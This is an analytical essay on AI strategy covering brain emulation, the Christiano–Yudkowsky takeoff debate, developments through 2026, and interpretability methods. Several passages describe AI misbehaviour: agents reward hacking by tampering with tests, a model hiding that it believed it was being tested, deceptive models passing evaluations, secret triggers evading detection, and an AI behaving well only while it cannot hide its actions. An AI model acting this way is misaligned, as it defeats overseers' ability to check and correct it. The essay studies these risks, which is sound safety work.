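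Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, similarly favored connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, in a 2023 post. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites Byrnes and partly agrees with him about projects that don't try to work out the brain's learning algorithm. A commenter on the essay goes further and calls certain connectomics projects "one of the things I'm most enthusiastic about".

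Wiring maps might help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, note that the pieces of cortex mapped so far omit the deep-brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behavior. They think those circuits could give vital clues about what to reward AI systems for, which developers now work out largely by trial and error. If they are right, the most useful partial result of brain mapping would be one that helps make AI safer, and it could come long before any emulation.

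The essay replies that a method able to copy a whole brain could copy a chunk of cortex sooner, and AI developers could then train that chunk for their own purposes. This is a good reason to doubt that scanning would stay harmless indefinitely, but a weaker objection to mapping the brain's wiring today, because a map alone is not a working copy of any part of the brain.

Eth instead recommends nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain at a finer scale than single cells. Microscopes can show the structure of a dead brain but not its activity, and Eth argues that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the synapses between them. Emulation would probably need that detail, while neuromorphic AI might need only general principles of how the brain works. Probes should therefore speed up emulation more than they speed up neuromorphic AI.

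Probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to AI built from scratch. Eth accepts this, but expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together because they need many of the same inputs. A small shift is therefore more likely to reverse their order than to move neuromorphic AI ahead of AI built from scratch. Suppose neuromorphic AI is due in 2060 and emulation in 2062, with AI built from scratch much later. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives a year before neuromorphic AI. If they bring emulation forward by only four years, neuromorphic AI still comes first, and three years sooner than it would have without probes.

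The proposal therefore depends on probes helping emulation more than they help AI, and Eth may be too optimistic about how much more. Probes would show what neurons do while a living brain learns, which is what someone looking for the brain's learning algorithm would want to see. Bostrom's preference for scanning seems safer, but it helps only if scans can lead to emulation without such recordings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposed combining automated scanning with laboratory experiments on neurons, but Eth doubts that this would capture enough detail.

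### Where emulation stands

Researchers now have complete, checked wiring maps, called connectomes, of an adult female fruit fly's brain and an adult male's whole central nervous system. Mapping of mammal brains is much less advanced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

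The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion. Both would probably cost more than that today, because mammalian neurons are large and hard to trace.

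Recording what neurons do is even harder. According to the same report, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The best results cover about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. In mammals, physical limits will probably keep whole-brain recording extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

This supports Eth's complaint that structure isn't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, learning how structure predicts activity, and applying this to maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible for emulation, but it makes Bostrom's coupling more worrying. It requires a general method for turning brain structure into working models well before anyone emulates a human, and AI developers could use that partial result.

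Simulations of the fly have advanced quickly. Models built on its connectome have predicted how neurons in its feeding and grooming circuits respond. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a company called Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, and that mouse and human brains are the next declared targets. An announcement quoted in Clark's *The First whole-brain emulation* (2026) says the question for the mouse is now "one of scale, not of kind".

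That seems too quick. Researchers can't record a whole mouse brain at the level of single neurons, so they would have to infer much of what they can measure directly in smaller animals. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signals that change how circuits behave. And the field has no consensus on what counts as a "good enough" emulation, one scientist told MIT's McGovern Institute.

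Processing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one current AI chip could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a mouse brain, but the model would need several times the chip's memory.

### Has brain mapping fed AI?

Bostrom lists several AI techniques that drew on the study of brains and behavior, including artificial neurons and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. These techniques came from broad ideas in neuroscience and psychology, before anyone had mapped a nervous system in detail. The worm connectome has been available for forty years, but it is hard to name a method in today's leading AI systems that came from it.

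*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI. It attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress so far, and argues that a project close to success would be different. That could be true, but the claim has no track record to support it, so a funder should be less confident in it than the essay is.

There is better evidence that people would use such results if they had them. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom named AI among the possible practical applications of emulation research. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recommends emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Flourish, a company that the essay says has $500 million in funding, employs a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Companies like this also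 weaken the case against emulation projects a little, since they are already looking for what those projects might inadvertently reveal.

So far, AI seems to have helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. Zanichelli and colleagues credit recent AI methods with cutting key errors in tracing neurons by a factor of ten or more. Researchers also fit brain models using the kinds of chips and software that AI developers use to train neural networks. If this continues, AI will be a precursor of emulation.

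### Emulation when AI is far ahead

Bostrom noted in 2014 that a push for emulation could change which technology arrived first only if AI was slightly ahead. He also thought emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. AI built without brain maps has since moved far ahead. Saad (2025) contrasts its impressive progress with the modest progress on detailed emulations of the human brain, which may not be feasible for decades.

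Both e and n in the worked example are therefore now very small. If each were 0.01, the program would raise the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Emulation research could still do harm by improving existing AI systems, which would make dangerous AI arrive sooner without changing which kind of AI came first.

The default has also changed. Bostrom's preferred alternative to neuromorphic AI was a system designed from first principles, and its makers might even be able to prove theorems about it. Today's developers instead train very large neural networks and understand only partly how they work. His complaint that imitation replaces understanding applies to many of these systems, although they imitate human writing rather than human brains. Neuromorphic AI's disadvantage relative to the default is therefore probably smaller than it looked in 2014. In the worked example, lowering neuromorphic AI's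 risk from 45 to 35 percent was enough to make the program beneficial, but this matters only if emulation still has a real chance of coming first.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work and are not obviously more trustworthy. It roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk at a rate of only 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Most of that value comes from scenarios in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations then somehow greatly reduce the risk. The memo considers both unlikely.

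A moratorium on AI would revive some of the old argument for emulation, but also the risk that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI. If the rules covered large neural networks but not AI derived from brain research, developers would have a strong reason to join emulation projects, and neuromorphic AI could become the easiest way around the ban.

Without a moratorium, AI systems may do much of the remaining work of tracing neurons and fitting models, and emulation could then arrive much sooner than today's costs suggest. It would still arrive after AI capable of advanced neuroscience. Emulated people could help with later, more powerful systems, but somebody else would already have had to ensure that the AI that built the emulations was safe.

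## AGI arriving in an otherwise unchanged world

AI that could finish the work on brain emulation would have precursors of its own. People discussing AGI often ignore these and imagine it arriving in the world as it is when they write. How serious this mistake is depends on how much weaker AI systems change the world before AGI arrives. If they change it little, it is reasonable to imagine AGI arriving in today's world, and precursors matter less in every other AI case too.

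### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" is the best-known case that weaker AI will change a great deal. In a short companion post, "Arguments about fast takeoff", he writes that he expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before AGI arrives, while people who expect a fast takeoff think something will make weaker AI far less useful. "Slow takeoff" is therefore a slightly misleading name for his view, because he expects AI to have large effects sooner than they do.

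The argument has two premises. First, a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out how to build, so if many people are trying, somebody will build that version first. Second, an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would be almost as useful, bringing nearly as much economic growth and military power. So incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed. Christiano guessed that AI able to produce growth of perhaps 50 percent a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI able to produce 100 percent.

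Christiano argues that competition for profit makes AGI unlikely to arrive without precursors. If a company could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed the world, and then collected six months of enormous profits. AGI could arrive without precursors only if every investor missed this opportunity. He also argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and will already have sped up the field.

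Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, any four years containing the one-year doubling would count. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. World output has lately grown by around 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in the history of the world economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an outsider's account of the dispute, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

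Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to his first premise. He thinks they were an exception for special reasons, including the large gap in energy between chemical and nuclear explosives. He considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best counterargument, since a modest change to the brain produced a species that builds spaceships. He answers that evolution did not select chimps for skill with technology, so they lacked improvements that an engineer would have made. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

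### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, replied at length in 2021. He granted that a breakthrough nearly always follows a slightly worse version, which people can point to afterwards as a precedent. But he argued that having most of a technology's ideas doesn't mean having most of its effect.

An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights would not necessarily have 95 percent of the final system's ability. Yudkowsky says chimps have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but nowhere near 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 airplane, but none was a slower but working airplane.

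His clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Let k be the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After n generations:

Neutrons = starting neutrons × kⁿ

In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a k of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while a k of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. An hour before the reactor worked, it almost worked, but its output was negligible. If AI that improves AI behaves like this, the mediocre version might come only a month, or an hour, before the great one.

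The threshold at which an AI's behavior changes can also depend on its surroundings. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it if it didn't, but an AI that could hide everything would lack that reason. The operators of the first AI would be encouraged by its good behavior, even though one with only slightly more ability might act completely differently.

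Yudkowsky also points to slow institutions. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he notes, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so cutting the design time to an hour would hardly help. Laws would still restrict trade and migration even if machine translation were flawless. The rules that already stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. He therefore expected world output to stay on its trend until an AI strong enough to bypass these institutions killed everyone.

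He also doubted that alarm would do much good. The world was alarmed about Covid, but regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. People who expect early AI to frighten governments into sensible policy may be assuming that officials would react as they themselves would.

### What each side needs

Christiano and Yudkowsky can both accept that AI improves continuously. Christiano's argument also requires that AI become more useful as it becomes more capable, and that people use weaker AI before something much stronger arrives. He acknowledges the second requirement, and thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing. Yudkowsky's argument requires a threshold that makes a large difference, with little time between systems just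 below it and systems far above it. Slow institutions support his argument because they hold back the effects of systems below the threshold.

Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's second premise has exceptions, but they don't show that it fails for AI. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano expects such jumps when a well-funded team enters a field in which few people have spent much, but not in an industry that has already spent trillions.

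The argument from institutions is harder to dismiss because it assumes nothing unusual about intelligence. But it applies only to activities that need permission. A company that can't get permission to build houses with AI can still use it to write software. Drexler argues in the newsletter *AI Prospects* that even obvious obstacles may prove illusory because advances will flow through new channels.

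Time may be short under either view. Christiano warned that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared in advance. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reviews a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The model predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

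### Three paths to AGI

In a December 2025 article, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut of Forethought objected to planning as if AGI will be added to the present world. They argued that the early effects of AI change who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, so the order in which those effects arrive changes what is worth doing now. The article compares three hypothetical paths.

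In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Institutions roughly like today's then suddenly face extremely advanced AI agents, some possibly rogue. Preparing to automate safety research is especially important on this path, and preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying. Most other problems can wait until superintelligent AI can help with them, if that AI is safe.

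In a turbocharged economy, AI agents take on longer and longer tasks. Growth and research speed up in many fields, though research still needs people. Society learns by trial and error how to live with agents of roughly human ability. Many people lose their jobs and a few become extremely rich. By the time an intelligence explosion begins, AI is a much bigger political issue and different groups may be in power. The world might be richer and more practiced at handling new technology, or it might be in turmoil, with small elites making the important decisions out of public view. The useful work now would be to develop technical and legal rules for AI agents and to keep any one group from gaining too much power.

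The third path, which Forethought calls "epistemics first", begins with AI changing how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. People with the right systems would understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large groups might reach agreements that they can't reach now. That favors preparing for ambitious international coordination and relying less on plans that assume today's ways of making decisions. The danger is that AI misleads the people who depend on it, so it would help to be able to measure which systems deserve trust.

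A project that looks good on one path to AGI can be nearly useless on another. Years spent winning the trust of a few senior officials might help in a silent explosion, but not in a turbocharged economy where the public has voted those officials out.

Forethought gives three reasons to think other uses of AI could spread before AGI arrives: today's systems seem close to being able to power large changes, technology rarely makes big jumps, and people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. These reasons answer the argument for preparing only for the silent explosion, which is that progress to AGI will be too fast for other uses to spread first. The second is Christiano's view again, and it won't persuade anyone convinced by Yudkowsky's examples. The other two are better because anyone can check them against what current systems do and how fast people adopt them.

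The other argument for this focus is leverage. If hardly anyone else is preparing for a silent explosion, each extra person may accomplish more there, which can in principle make up for its low probability. Suppose the silent path has a 20 percent chance and the other paths have 80 percent between them. Work on the silent path then breaks even if it does four times as much good when that path occurs as other work does when one of the others occurs. Forethought replies that early work has extra leverage on the other paths too, and that in practice people often aren't well placed to help in a silent explosion. It considers a focus on the silent path less robust than its supporters think, but not clearly wrong, which seems fair. A factor of four is possible, but anyone relying on it should be able to justify it.

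The article also suggests that people might change the order. If the silent path is the most dangerous, speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, could make it less likely. This is differential technological development applied within AI, but coupling is a problem here too, because a better general model for running negotiations will probably also be better at AI research.

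### Who else will be working on the problem

Takeoff speed also changes a safety researcher's job. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research, and their task is simply to solve technical problems. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems show up first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and many people in industry work on them for commercial reasons. Safety researchers should then look for the problems that industry will neglect.

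Shlegeris had to rethink several well-known proposals in this light, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the right answer, and using current AI to help people evaluate its successor's answers. He had wondered what kind of work the inventors of such schemes thought they were doing. He came to think that companies would obviously try the simple versions anyway, and that the inventors' contribution was to work out in advance how far the methods could go. Choosing a research project in a slow takeoff therefore depends on predicting which ideas will become obvious, when, and to whom.

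This fits Yudkowsky's argument better than it may seem to. Companies have good reason to fix an AI system that ignores instructions, because customers notice, but much less reason to fix a problem that appears only when a system can hide what it is doing. If such thresholds exist, the problems that appear past them are among those industry is most likely to neglect, even in a slow takeoff.

### Looking for what a scenario leaves out

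Drexler's October 2024 article *Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat* calls for strategies based on coherent scenarios and warns that incoherence could be lethal. A scenario would be incoherent if, for example, AI could break into any computer but nobody had used AI to make computers harder to break into. The introduction to *AI Prospects* says that studying developments together reveals opportunities that studying them separately would miss. It predicts that AI will produce provably secure software at scale, which would change what rivals can verify about each other and so what agreements they can trust.

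That prediction has begun to come true. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. But AI-assisted attacks were rising at the same time, and secure software helps defenders much more if it arrives before the attacks. A coherent scenario still needs an order of events, and Drexler gives little guidance about it. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about which effects will come first or how a world of highly capable AI might go badly wrong.

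A checklist can help with the same problem. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, lists dozens of developments that might happen before AGI and matter to AI strategy. Readers can give each one a probability and press a button to generate a random future. Alternatively, they can generate five years at a time and revise the probabilities after each step. Kokotajlo suspects that this is less biased than the usual way of writing scenarios, in which authors choose an ending and fill in a past to justify it.

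Parts of the list have held up well. It includes software that completes code as phones complete text messages, AI that understands words like "honest", and powerful theorem provers, all of which now exist. It warns that automated discovery of software flaws might favor attackers in the years before AGI, and that quantum computers could break current encryption. In December 2026 a threat to encryption came from AI instead, when *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Other entries, such as factories that build things atom by atom, are no closer to mattering for AI strategy. Kokotajlo deliberately included too much, so a few correct entries are weak evidence of his foresight.

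The button treats the list's entries as independent, a limitation Kokotajlo points out, but several entries can share a cause. If code completion, language understanding, theorem proving and flaw-finding each had a 30 percent chance, the button would produce all four less than 1 percent of the time. But progress in large general models brought all four, so the true chance of getting them together was much closer to 30 percent. Kokotajlo once decided that his probabilities were too high because the futures they generated looked too crazy. The world of late 2026 would probably have looked crazy in 2020 too, so seeming crazy is weak evidence against a scenario.

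### The record to December 2026

Public AI systems still fall short of AGI, so their effects so far are the effects of AGI's precursors. More than a billion people use AI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) calculated that Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

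Christiano had suggested how to count such figures as evidence when large AI models were on course to earn only about $1 billion in 2023. On his view, AI revenue has to climb through every level on its way to tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast view, he supposed, AGI might cut in anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold rise equally likely to be the last. That range contains six tenfold rises. Revenue of $100 billion a year has passed four of them, which leaves only a third of the fast-takeoff scenarios:

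Odds of slow takeoff now = earlier odds ÷ (1/3) = earlier odds × 3

Someone who began at even odds would now give slow takeoff a 75 percent chance.

Steven Byrnes objected that belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of weaker AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He argued that AI short of AGI could always obviously do more than $1 billion of work a year, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry. In his view, weaker AI might become as important as the internet and then level off, without changing what anyone should do about AGI. Christiano asked why it would level off at a particular figure. Byrnes's objection was strong at $1 billion but is weaker now, because translation programs never did much to bring AGI closer, while today's systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a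 growing share of their research.

That research matters more to the dispute than the revenue does, because Christiano predicted that AI would noticeably speed up AI research before it could take over that work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research.

Yudkowsky's bottlenecks are also real, even in software, which needs few permits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported these results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Evidently, much of the other work needed to turn an idea into a product that people use is still slow.

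Criminals have fewer such delays. In November 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So AI weaker than AGI can do widespread harm without any ability that human attackers lack, and defenders often failed to use the years of warning they had.

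The politics of AI have changed more than the economy. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

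AI was also a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had not decided many races, but that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Such legislation would still need the president's signature.

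In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that many people would privately wonder whether he was right, but that public opinion would stop them from saying so. The heads of the largest AI companies are now publicly asking for limits on their own industry, so the second part of his forecast looks wrong. His comparison with Covid has held up better so far. These calls and the election have not yet produced a binding limit on frontier AI, and much of what worried voters had little to do with losing control of it.

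Anyone planning for AGI to arrive in the world of 2018, or even of 2024, is therefore planning for a world that no longer exists. Christiano was right that weaker AI would be widely useful and start to speed up AI research. But Yudkowsky's central claim was about a threshold, and weaker AI could be extremely useful and still be below it. We therefore cannot use the revenue figures or the election results to rule out a threshold ahead.

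### Output growth and models the public cannot see

Christiano could be right that the world changes first and still lose his own test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI progress shows up in world output well before AI is superintelligent. A reply to the essay offers a simple model, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers:

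World output = human output + AI output

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. If AI output grew a little more slowly, total output would double over four years before it first doubled in one, and takeoff would count as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year, total output would rise by only about an eighth before the year in which it doubled.

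Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that over the past year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, and one company's growth is weak evidence of the whole industry's. Anthropic's growth also slowed to 47 percent in the latest quarter, though four such quarters would still multiply revenue almost fivefold. If the value of AI's work grew at roughly these rates until it rivaled that of human work, takeoff would count as fast. Rapid growth therefore supports Christiano's claim that weaker AI matters, but makes his prediction less likely to pass the four-year test.

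The timing also counts against him. For world output to double over the four years ending in 2028, after growth of about 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by roughly 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens and such AI then expands the economy quickly, a one-year doubling will probably come before a four-year one. Yudkowsky's prediction that output would stay on trend until the very end has not failed yet, but it can hardly fail before then.

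Yudkowsky also expected prototypes to be far more advanced than products. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

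If the labs do stop releasing their best models, Christiano's argument will apply inside them but much less outside. Each new system would still follow a slightly worse one, but the public, most governments and most safety researchers would no longer get to use the worse one first. AGI could then arrive in a world that earlier AI had thoroughly changed and still surprise nearly everyone in it, much as in Forethought's silent explosion. Legislators would be writing rules based on the last models they had seen. To keep the benefit of the precursors, they would need a way to inspect unreleased models, and Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the labs would provide one.

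## Interpretability tools

An evaluator at an AI company would need a way to tell a safe model from one that only behaves well during tests. The model's answers may not be enough, since a deceptive model could give the same answers as an honest one. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network represents and computes internally, seems to offer a solution. If people could read a model's internal reasoning, they could catch a dangerous model before its release.

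This would be true of a good enough tool that appeared today. But researchers will build worse tools first, and developers can use those to improve their models. By the time a good enough tool exists, the models it has to check will be more advanced, and people will have other ways of checking them.

### How the main methods work

When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model can record them all, but working out what they mean is hard.

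The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record activations while the model reads two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and look for the weighted sum that best separates them:

Probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are activations, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit their examples. A high score on new text suggests that the model is again representing a falsehood. Probes take little compute to run, but researchers have to know what to look for and have labeled examples of it. A probe fitted to examples of a model lying on request may work poorly on a model that lies for its own purposes.

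A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. People or AI models then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël doubted that researchers could ever list a model's features. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël admitted being surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, but still saw serious gaps. A dictionary that captures only 65 percent of the variation in the activations describes a much weaker model than the real one. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger, a dictionary built from text without the trigger may contain no sign of the misbehavior. And a feature for lying may show only that the model can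 recognize lies.

The newest tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together at Anthropic. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original, so the descriptions have to carry information about it. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as it went on. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed such findings with other methods.

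Because of a statistical error, neuroscientists who showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation of a trained model is therefore weak evidence of how the model works until someone has shown that the same method doesn't produce an equally convincing explanation of a random network.

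### What partial understanding gives developers

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who supports interpretability research, argued that some of it might eventually have to become private. He expected that if researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would stumble on serious improvements in capability first. His concern is another case of Bostrom's technology coupling, in which interpretability research also leads to more capable AI. Soares did not think the field was close to that point yet, and he considered it much more urgent to keep ordinary capabilities research private.

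Other researchers replied that interpretability had had almost no effect on capabilities, and challenged anyone to name a major advance that had depended on it. One of them proposed testing whether each new method improved a safety score and whether it also improved general ability. This test would identify methods that directly make a model more capable, but it would miss an insight that another team reads about and builds into a different model, which is closer to what Soares feared.

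The usual answer to the challenge is an architecture called Hyena. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with every earlier word, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. Anthropic researchers had found parts of attention, called induction heads, that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. If "Harry Potter" appears once in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Designers of architectures that need less computation used small recall tasks like this to find what their designs lacked. Hyena, published in 2023, did well on such tasks, and its designers reported that it matched attention in modest-sized language models with about 20 percent less training compute.

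Interpretability clearly contributed something here, but tests of recall are older than the work on induction heads, and the designers might have found the same weakness without that work. Hyena also did not replace attention in the leading language models. Its best-known descendant is the architecture of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Charbel-Raphaël, who had warned in 2023 that interpretability could be harmful because it helps capabilities, later mostly withdrew the warning and wrote that interpretability "hasn't significantly boosted capabilities yet". The review still allows that interpretability might one day lead to a new kind of AI that learns from much less data.

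The skeptics were right about the record up to about 2024. But Soares predicted what would happen once the tools worked well, so a period in which they worked badly can't refute his prediction. The better test is what developers do with the tools now that they are improving.

### Interpretability in training

The startup Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) lists many uses for them, including auditing and debugging models, editing what models have learned, controlling how they train, and passing only the desired behaviors on to smaller models. A company can use most of these to make a model safer or more profitable, and often the same change does both.

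Reward hacking is a good example. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and agents sometimes find ways to collect the reward without doing the work, such as tampering with the tests that check their code. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and probes that detect it as it happens. Suppose a fifth of the rewarded attempts in a training run are cheats. A developer who finds and discards them gets a more honest agent, and probably a better programmer, because those rewards no longer teach it to cheat.

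This is the kind of spillover Soares predicted, although its size is unknown. The same probes also make agents safer right away, whereas his argument requires capability gains to come well before safety gains. Developers had strong reasons to reduce cheating by other means too, such as writing better tests, so only the improvement beyond what those means would have achieved can be attributed to the probes.

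Recent findings about individual neurons may matter more. Many researchers had believed that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and this belief was a major reason for building sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by Goodfire, argues that it was mostly mistaken. In preliminary audits of an open language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90 percent of the units examined had one main function. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a related Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

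An engineer could read that result as a hint about how to run models with less computation. It is only a hint, because a computer may have to calculate an activation to determine whether it is weak, and many companies already build models that use a small part of the network at a time. But the result does show how research meant to explain a network can suggest a way to improve it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. That interest could be about safety, capability or both.

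Capabilities research has also helped interpretability. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model that many interpretability researchers studied. Nearly all of them did after changes that engineers had invented to help deep networks learn, with the model's size and training data unchanged. If this holds for today's largest models, capabilities research has been making them easier to interpret without anyone intending it. testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results apply to those labs' unpublished architectures. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also still far from knowing what a model is planning.

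### Tools that favor defenders

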